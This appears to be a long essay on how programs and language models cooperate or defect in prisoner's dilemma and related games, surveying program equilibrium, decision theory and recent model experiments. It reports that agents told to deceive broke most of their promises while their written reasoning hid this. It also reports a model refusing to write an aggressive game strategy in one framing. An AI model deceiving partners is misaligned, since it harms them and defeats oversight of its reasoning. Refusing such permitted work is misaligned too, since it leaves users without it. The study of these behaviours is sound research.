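A real program can't search forever. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended Löb's theorem to searches of limited length. Two FairBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer. The two FairBots don't need to share code or even a programming language.

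FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 points when defecting would earn 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with its copies and with FairBot, but exploits unconditional cooperators. They defend this exploitation by pointing out that much of the world "cooperates" without expecting anything in return. For example, a cold virus could mutate and make its host seriously ill, but nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return for it not doing so.

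Oesterheld is less sure that it is wise to exploit an unconditional cooperator submitted by a strategic person. That person might have chosen at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that first tests how other programs treat unconditional cooperators. An exploiter has no way to distinguish the real game from the test.

### Simulation that ends

Proofs are of little use against a program that nobody can analyze, such as a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to simulation and gives a simple way to stop the loop. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move.

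When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. But each level has a probability ε of cooperating at once and ending the chain. The chance that the chain is still going after n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The level that ends the chain cooperates, and every level above it copies that move. The two programs therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

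The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector, which lowers its payoff. The table shows that raising ε increases this loss under the conventional payoffs but reduces the computing needed to play against a copy.

| ε | Average number of simulations against a copy | Program's score against a defector | Defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
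| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

The scores in the last row match those of generous tit for tat against a constant defector when q is one third. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat because it copies its partner's simulated move, as tit for tat copies its partner's last move. More exactly, the program always cooperates when the simulated partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability ε when the simulated partner defects. In effect, ε does in a one-round game what q does in a repeated one.

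The limit on ε follows from this. Suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability x. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x, and the other player expects

3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y)

points. This is highest at x = 1, where it equals 3, as long as ε is at most one third. Molander's formula for q* gives the same limit. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is two thirds, as Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, reports.

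That note also shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another, although their methods differ greatly. PrudentBot needs an adjustment first, because if it cooperates only with programs that are certain to defect against defectors, it defects against the simulating program, which occasionally cooperates with them. The copy-only program defects against all three.

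Simulation becomes harder in larger groups. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is below one half, the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which fixes in advance how many levels deep the simulations go. Their programs can then sustain nearly all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. They also proved that simulation can't sustain all of those outcomes without shared random numbers.

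### Agents that know they are alike

Two agents may know that they are similar even if they can't read each other's code. Many AI agents run on the same few models, so one may well meet a near-copy of itself. Anatol Rapoport, who later submitted tit for tat to Axelrod's tournaments, argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players should cooperate even in a single round. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". For two near-identical agents, the reasoning runs as follows.

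1. The agents reason in almost the same way and face the same choice.
2. They will therefore almost certainly choose the same action, just as two good students who add up the same numbers get the same total.
3. So the only likely outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
4. Each agent prefers mutual cooperation.
5. Each agent should therefore cooperate.

Causal decision theorists can accept the first four statements and still reject the fifth. In their view, an agent should choose an action by its effects, and neither agent's choice affects the other's. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other agent does. An agent that defects will probably find that its twin has defected too, but cooperating would not have changed the twin's move.

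Evidential decision theorists think an agent should choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. They recommend cooperating with a twin because doing so is good news about the twin. Technically Exists' *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* describes a case in which this rule is costly. A reliable predictor investigates whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1 million. It then sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house has termites and the owner won't pay, or if the house has none and the owner will. An owner who follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is a sign that the house is free of termites. But paying doesn't change whether the house has termites, and anyone who can set up such a scheme can take the owner's money.

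Functional decision theory aims to avoid both results. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure and judges each option by what would follow if every instance of the procedure produced it. Near-identical agents then cooperate, and the homeowner keeps the $1,000. But nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a given procedure. These theories also support cooperation only toward agents whose choices are linked in the way each theory requires, so whether they offer humans any protection is a separate dispute.

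Real agents are rarely exact copies, so it matters how much similarity is enough for cooperation. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) give one answer in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Let b be an agent's estimate of the probability that, if it changes its action, the other agent will make the same change. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. An agent that abandons mutual cooperation expects b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b points, which is less than 2 when b is above one half. An agent that abandons mutual defection expects 2b points, which is more than 1 also when b is above one half. So above that value, mutual cooperation is stable and mutual defection isn't. A causal decision theorist would defect at any value of b.

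Kundu and colleagues then tested nine language models. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and had it make each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at the highest similarity levels.

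The models' written reasoning suggests they cooperated out of self-interest. They almost never mentioned the players' joint welfare, and they used superrational arguments more often as similarity rose. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favor evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, more capable agents may be more willing to cooperate with near-copies of themselves.

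But the models judged the evidence of similarity poorly. The supposed source of the score, whether moral dilemmas, personality tests or random coin tosses, made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 treated the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

When the models rated one another's similarity themselves, they gave high scores even where their answers differed widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, scores based on actual agreement led to almost no cooperation, while the models' own ratings led to about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating. But a model that cooperates because of a meaningless score will also cooperate with a defector that presents one.

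### Comparing mechanisms in CoopEval

Agents can also change the game before they play it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this, mediators and contracts, alongside repetition and reputation. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points.

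The models played four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the traveler's dilemma, each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. This game has the same structure as Conitzer's example of two agents choosing quality. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. The public goods game has three players, each of whom can contribute to a common pot or take a share without contributing.

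A mediator is a third party that announces a rule and then acts for any agent that delegates its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If both delegate, they get 2 points each. If only one does, the mediator defects against the other, which then gets at most 1. Delegating is also safe, because the mediator never cooperates for an agent whose partner hasn't delegated.

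A contract changes the payoffs by having agents pay one another for certain actions. Suppose an agent that defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does, so even a purely selfish agent cooperates.

The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, the players voted on the proposals, and they then chose whether to use the winner. Under repetition and reputation, the models saw the last three rounds and there was an 80% chance of another, well above the 50% that grim trigger and tit for tat need to sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation can sustain full cooperation in a demanding kind of equilibrium. For mechanisms that depend on future rounds, this requires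 a high enough chance of another round. They proved a weaker result for the simpler form of reputation. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved across the four games. Mutual defection counts as 0% and full cooperation as 100%. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps in which models with above-average scores gained population share.

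| Mechanism | Even mix of models | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including records of partners' past partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned the least. It also earned the least under repetition, mediators and contracts, partly because it sometimes identified the best action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Being better at finding the best action therefore led models to choose whichever earned more, cooperation or defection. This supports the hopeful argument only where something has already changed the incentives.

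The rise to nearly 100% needs a similar qualification, because selection could only choose among six fixed models and removed those that handled the mechanisms badly. In García and van Veelen's simulations, cooperation collapsed because new strategies kept arriving, whereas no new models were added here. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists deceptive and exploitative opponents among the tests still to be done.

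Mediators and contracts did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, so contracts did better at first, but the difference disappeared once those models became less common. Contracts didn't always divide the gains evenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 56% and was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

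### Why reputation did so badly

A reputation can sustain cooperation only if a good record brings better treatment. Under the reputation mechanisms in CoopEval, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, so an agent gained little by building a good record.

The models also rarely forgave, defecting against 80% to 100% of partners that had just defected, so q was at most 0.2. For comparison, with a benefit of twice the cost and δ at 0.8, an agent that keeps the same partner can sustain cooperation with a q of up to 1 − 1/(0.8 × 2), or 0.375. Many records were bad from the beginning, because all the models except the Gemini versions defected in 50% to 100% of their first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Partners changed every round, so each early defection gave several other agents a reason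 to defect.

The models did worse when they also saw the records of a player's past partners, although in theory this information should help them tell whether a player who defected was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector. Cooperation under reputation even rose when the researchers showed the models fewer past rounds or lowered the chance of another round, although a shorter future makes a good reputation less valuable. Tewolde suggests that the models had trouble interpreting the histories and had no way to agree on a norm for judging them. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in their reasoning for 58% of decisions, far more than under any other mechanism.

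These results apply to two particular reputation systems. A marketplace might do much better if it gave every agent a simple rating under a published rule, since the models would then have much less to interpret.

### What each mechanism presupposes

Every one of these routes to cooperation relies on something that the agents can't supply just by being capable.

| Route to cooperation | What has to be in place |
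|---|---|
| Readable code | The published code is the code that runs, and the other side can analyze or simulate it |
| Similarity | The evidence reflects how the agents behave in such games, and nobody can fake it |
| Repetition | Partners recognize each other and will probably meet again |
| Reputation | Records are accurate, identities last, and agents judge past conduct by similar standards |
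| Mediators | A third party follows its announced rule, and the agents trust it to act for them |
| Contracts | Someone can observe what the agents did and make them pay |

Honest disclosure is a demanding condition. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single round, and answer "no, not yet", mainly because real agents have no perfectly reliable way to exchange source code. A commenter on a link to Oesterheld's note on the forum LessWrong (the gears to ascension, 2023) predicted that mutual defection would easily return if agents could sometimes fake their code or had unequal computing power. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs merely searched their opponents' code for certain words. He recalls that the winner contained those words but defected.

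Owners must also want to disclose their agents' code. A charity may publish its code to reassure donors, but a trading firm whose gains are its rivals' losses has good reason to keep its code secret. Disclosure may therefore be most common where agents already have something to gain from each other.

Mediators and contracts require an outside authority, but they don't require agents to reveal how they think. If the authority enforces the contract described above with probability p, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 3 − 2p points on average. Cooperating earns 2, so the contract deters defection only if p is at least one half. For a payment of f points, the condition is p ≥ 1/f. A larger payment can make up for weak enforcement, but only if the defector has enough to pay and can't disappear before paying.

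## What language models do in experiments

The newer models in CoopEval nearly always defected in single rounds and rarely forgave a partner with a bad record. Most other experiments with language models use repeated games with one partner, where cooperation is easier to sustain. The researcher describes the game in a prompt, lists the moves so far and asks the model for its next one. The models receive no money, so only the prompt or their training can give them a reason to collect points.

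If capability leads to cooperation, newer and larger models should cooperate more than older and smaller ones. They should also forgive more, at least where they lose little by forgiving.

### Cooperation across developers and generations

The broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt gave the number of rounds in advance, usually ten, and labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F.

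Over these ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% for people playing a single prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the rates for the three largest groups of models, with older models first.

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
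| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Cooperation fell from one generation to the next among OpenAI's smaller models and rose among Google's. GPT-5 Mini, for example, cooperated about an eighth as often as GPT-4o Mini. The larger models didn't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

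Differences in strategic skill don't seem to explain why some models cooperate far more often than others. All 25 models did about equally well in games that test coordination or reasoning about other players' choices. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or use of step-by-step reasoning did. Affonso suggests that models learn logic and mathematics from much the same texts, and that each developer's later training then shapes their social behavior differently, though the experiments could not test this explanation.

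Anthropic's models come closest to what the hopeful argument predicts, since the larger ones cooperated about 30 percentage points more than Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in their opponents. The larger models of all three companies played only against fixed programs such as tit for tat, while most smaller models also played against one another. In rounds after the first, Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's.

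Opus answered cooperation with cooperation in 93% of cases and Haiku in 69%. Their response rates imply that, with partners who cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds and Haiku in about 37%, a gap of 12 points instead of 32. But this adjustment may be too large, because Opus's own cooperation prompted some of its partners' cooperation. Programs like tit for tat cooperate in return.

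Evidence on how step-by-step reasoning affects cooperation is mixed. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Piedrahita and colleagues. Both found that reasoning models can cooperate less than other models because they tend to choose what is best for themselves even when it harms the group. In Affonso's games, reasoning made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model V3.

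Newer reasoning models make fewer obvious mistakes. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, gave models a game in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other player does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated, while older models without built-in reasoning did so less consistently. Some of the defection in older models may therefore reflect confusion about the game rather than selfishness.

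### The final round

A known last round helps separate agents that cooperate to be repaid from agents that cooperate anyway, because defecting in that round always earns more. People still cooperate in about 10% to 20% of final rounds, according to research that Affonso cites, but the models' rates varied far more than that.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
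| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro's behavior is close to the best reply to a program like tit for tat, which doesn't account for when the game will end. It cooperates until the end, when cooperation would no longer be reciprocated, and then defects. In theory, this defection should spread back to earlier rounds. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sign of this, but it never played another model that might also have defected at the end.

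Claude Opus 4.6 behaved the same way in the last round as in the one before. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, since it cites fairness and mutual benefit as reasons until the end. Alternatively, it may not have reasoned backward from the last round. The difference matters to a partner because, in the second case, a later version that worked out this reasoning could stop cooperating at the end.

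Some developers' models may already have shifted from cooperating throughout a game to defecting at its end. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had models play one another for exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round, while GPT-5 defected only in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1, which are newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o respectively, both stopped cooperating at the end of Affonso's games. The two experiments used different prompts and opponents, so their results are only loosely comparable. De Melo and colleagues found that recent reasoning models range from steady cooperation to systematic defection in the last round.

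### How often models forgive

Affonso also measured each model's forgiveness (q), which is how often it cooperated after its partner defected. The rate was 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8% for GPT-5.4, 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The highest rates came from smaller or older models, such as Ministral 14B (24.1%) and GPT-4o Mini (18.3%). Llama 3.3 70B cooperated after 22.2% of defections but only 14.3% of cooperative moves, so its partners had no reason to cooperate with it.

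With the conventional payoffs, an agent in an endless game can safely forgive up to one-third of defections. The leading models forgave far less, which would hurt them if mistakes were common. Two agents that always answer cooperation with cooperation, but make errors in 1% of their moves, would cooperate about 84% of the time if they forgave defections as often as Opus did. If they forgave as often as Gemini 3 Flash, they would cooperate about 56% of the time, hardly more than two tit for tat players. If they forgave one-third of defections, they would cooperate 97% of the time.

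These low rates don't necessarily mean that the models are vindictive. Affonso's figures combine all opponents, including programs that always defect. A model that forgave every isolated lapse but soon gave up on constant defectors could have a low average. The games also had no random errors, and the models had less reason to repair a relationship because the end was known. The estimates for the larger models are also rough, because each played every program only once per game, and Opus's rate is based on 179 decisions.

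The payoffs also varied. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma with the strongest temptation, a player gets 7 points for defecting against a cooperator. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit for tat then averages 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation, so even a q of zero is too lenient to deter that player. In the mildest version, an agent could use a q as high as one-half and still deter defection. The one-third benchmark therefore fits only one of the ten games in these averages.

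In an earlier experiment, some models forgave far more. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with the conventional payoffs in which players didn't know which round would be the last. The players in one tournament were Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and a random player. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round. After a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, Claude cooperated again 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o Mini and 9.1% for Gemini.

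Claude's rate was well above the safe limit, so a partner could have gained by exploiting it, but the other players gained little at its expense. Over five phases, in which strategies with higher scores gained copies, Claude went from four copies to five. Gemini and the inferring program rose to six each, and GPT-4o Mini fell to three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one copy means little.

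The models' forgiveness also depended on which other players were in the tournament. In a tournament with ten standard programs but without Claude, GPT-4o Mini forgave 15.5% of these defections and Gemini forgave 3.4%. When the researchers kept putting a random player back into the population, the rates rose to 23.4% and 11.0%. The Harvard participants had likewise become more patient when defections could be accidental.

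### Two kinds of forgiveness

A single value of q combines two cases, and the difference between them matters for ending feuds. Either only the opponent defected in the previous round, or both players did. Pal and colleagues separated these cases by describing each possible previous round to a model and asking for its next move, 50 times per case. They called the options L and R and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma.

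After being exploited, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 13 times in 50. But after mutual defection, Claude always cooperated, Llama did so 28 times and Gemini 21 times. GPT-4o cooperated only if both players had cooperated in the previous round, which makes it as unforgiving as grim trigger.

Claude's answers match Forgiver, a strategy that retaliates when exploited and otherwise cooperates. Suppose agents A and B both use it and A defects by mistake. In the next round, A cooperates and B retaliates. A then retaliates while B cooperates, and the two keep taking turns defecting, as tit for tat players would. But the next error always ends this alternation, because it leaves the players either both cooperating, which they continue to do, or both defecting, after which both cooperate in the following round. When errors are rare,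 two such agents cooperate about 75% of the time in a long game, compared with 50% for tit for tat.

Forgiver has the same weakness as win-stay lose-shift, since a player gains by always defecting against it whenever the game might end. Claude's strategy was therefore an equilibrium only in the endless version. It still won 12 of 15 tournaments against the other models' strategies when games against its own copy were included. As with tit for two tats among people, its success depended on opponents not fully exploiting it.

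Claude also did not adjust to the length of the game, giving the same answers whether the chance of ending after each round was 1% or 50%, while Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as games got shorter. When the researchers instead made cooperating less rewarding, most of the models cooperated less, though not always consistently. Each model responded sensibly to some changes in incentives but not to others.

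### Which attitudes would spread

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied whether competition would favor cooperative agents, which how often a model cooperates today doesn't settle. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language for every style of prompt, and GPT-4o turned them into programs.

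The researchers then simulated populations of 12 players, each with one of these attitudes. In every match, a player used a strategy chosen at random from those with its attitude. After each round of matches, a copy of one player replaced another, and players with higher scores were more likely to be copied. This continued until all the players had the same attitude.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received three styles of prompt, which gives 12 combinations. The table shows how often aggressive players took over, and its third column gives the share expected if attitude had no effect on success.

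| Starting population | Moves reversed by error | Expected by chance | Aggressive takeovers across the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | None | 33% | 2% to 27% |
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 10% | 33% | 14% to 40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 67% | 12% to 65% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 67% | 52% to 77% |

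Without errors, aggressive players always did worse than chance. Cooperative players won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, and neutral players, who behaved much like them, won most often in the other two. The cooperative strategies generally retaliated, so aggression gained little. With GPT-5.4 Mini and the basic prompt, aggressive strategies averaged about 1 point a round against every type, while cooperative ones scored 3 against each other. Errors removed much of the cooperative players' advantage in every combination.

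Under one prompt, the models criticized and rewrote their strategies. Compared with the basic prompt, this helped the aggressive strategies more than the cooperative ones in all four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average payoff of aggressive players rose from 61% to 91% of the cooperative players' average, and they took over balanced populations 23% of the time, up from 2%. More careful thought made the models better at whichever attitude they were told to adopt, and they had more room to improve at being aggressive.

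The results varied a good deal between models, but Zúñiga Bolívar warns against attributing this to the developers' training alone. Each model also turned its own strategies into code, and the two Google models differed sharply from each other. The simulations started from assigned attitudes, so they show which attitudes succeed, not which ones the models would choose.

A later study found worse outcomes in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games about shared costs, risks and resources. It simulated users who copy the highest-earning agents. Larger groups came to consist mostly of selfish agents in all three games, and everyone did poorly. In groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of the games.

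Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether group size or the method of selection explains the contrast. The kind of game probably matters too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can withhold cooperation from just the partner that defected. Reciprocity protects cooperators much less in a public goods game, because a player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as well as the defector.

### What changes forgiveness

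Forgiving is easier when a player can tell an accident from a deliberate defection. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether messages help. Copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, played 30 rounds with 10% of moves reversed. Agents with a neutral prompt returned to cooperation after 22% of mutual defections when they could communicate, and after 9% when they couldn't.

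In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step with each other until both defected permanently. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped to cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly continued to do so.

Messages can also help deceptive agents. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the two-player game, their partners could respond by defecting, and simulated selection among the agent types favored honest, benevolent agents when messages were available. But in a four-player public goods game, messages raised a lone deceiver's payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round and lowered the payoff of each of its three benevolent partners from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceivers' written reasoning didn't reveal which promises they meant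 to break. A classifier using the network's internal activations separated broken promises from sincere ones, though the data contained only 25 sincere promises.

Models don't always act on apologies. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told two copies of a model how a round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologize, saw whether the other had apologized and then chose its next move. Claude Opus 4.8 apologized even after mutual cooperation. Mistral Large 3 apologized after being exploited, but kept defecting even when its partner cooperated.

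In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could also take over part of the other's penalty. After one player had defected against a cooperator, this led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral. Paying compensation resembles contrite tit for tat, in which the player at fault accepts a loss to end the feud, but compensation works only if the victim responds to it. Each scenario ended after one further move, so the experiment can't show whether the repaired cooperation would have lasted.

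A partner's reputation affects how models treat that partner from the start. De Melo and colleagues told Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o that a questionnaire had found their partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that no information was available. The models then played 20 rounds against a scripted partner. They cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% of the time with those described as competitive.

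The partner's actual behavior had a larger effect, and cooperation with generous partners reached 74.4%. Claude and Gemini corrected a misleading first impression more readily than GPT-4o did. The models also cooperated more when a picture of the partner's face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploitation. The models in CoopEval had struggled to interpret other players' histories, so these results support the idea that simple ratings would work better for them. But an incorrect rating could also lead partners to distrust a cooperative agent.

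Language models often cooperated less when they had a longer history of past rounds, even though longer memory should help agents distinguish a lapse from a habit. Liu and colleagues tested seven open models in four games that had a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds they showed each model, from none to 80. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew, usually after peaking at five rounds or fewer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds visible and 20.6% with 80.

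The content of the history caused much of the decline. When the researchers replaced the history with an equally long record of invented cooperation, the models cooperated much more. Old defections seem to stay in the prompt and trigger new retaliation long after they have stopped being informative. A tit for tat player avoids this because it looks only at its opponent's last move.

The models that kept cooperating wrote more about future gains and less about past harm. To test whether this focus affected cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on forward-looking explanations from a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games. Telling models not to reason before they answered also often reduced the decline in cooperation. So agents with the better memory that Millidge expects to favor cooperation may also need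 a way to give old offenses less weight.

### Why the results conflict

The same model can look cooperative in one experiment and selfish in another. Both of the largest comparisons included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini.

| Model | Payne and Alloui-Cros: 10% chance of ending each round | Affonso: usually ten rounds, known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% cooperation | 29% cooperation |
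| GPT-4o Mini | 88% cooperation | 50% cooperation |

The opponents and the mix of games differed as well, but how long players expected the game to last probably explains part of the gap. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested this directly by raising the chance that a game would end after each round to 75%. With the conventional payoffs, cooperation can be sustained only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and here it was 25%. Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 2.2%, and its copies grew from two to 16 in a population of 24. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 95.7% of the time and disappeared from the population. But in the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o Mini had finished with three copies and Gemini with two.

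Instructions can affect a model's choices as much as incentives do. Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt that already described a player's reward as its total points. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost every time. With a partner that reciprocates, steady defection soon earns only 1 point a round, while steady cooperation earns 3. The models seem to have interpreted the added sentence as a request to compete. When the researchers wrote "Be a saint" instead, four of the five models tested always cooperated.

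Payne and Alloui-Cros also told models to maximize their score, but cooperation stayed high in the longer games. They asked for reasons before each move and gave the models the full history with that partner, while Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter and no explanation. Perhaps models need to reason about the future before they connect a high score with cooperation. How a deployed agent treats other agents may depend heavily on a sentence its owner wrote without thinking about them.

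The story used to present a game can also affect how a model responds. When Willis and colleagues described the dilemma as academics deciding whether to share their findings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. It stopped refusing when they changed the setting to commercial engineering, although the payoffs had the same structure.

Language models' training data includes a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues found that models recognized the game even when the prompt disguised it as something like a trade negotiation, and used well-known strategies to play it. Pal and colleagues removed all the usual vocabulary, and the models' answers still closely matched named strategies such as Forgiver and grim trigger.

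Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that models can't simply recite the literature when the length of the game is uncertain and the opponents are other language models. In their written reasons, the models often discussed how long the game might last and what the partner was trying to do. But familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma may still make cooperation look more robust than it is. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B cooperated steadily in that game however many past rounds it saw, but its cooperation in the less famous trust game fell from 51.2% with two visible rounds to 9.5% with 80.

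## Conditions that make defection the best reply

When Payne and Alloui-Cros made their games much shorter, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating. That was a sound response, because a self-interested agent benefits from cooperating only if something later depends on it. Very short games are one of several situations that remove the reward for cooperating, and some of these situations can push out even an agent that would rather cooperate.

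### A known last round

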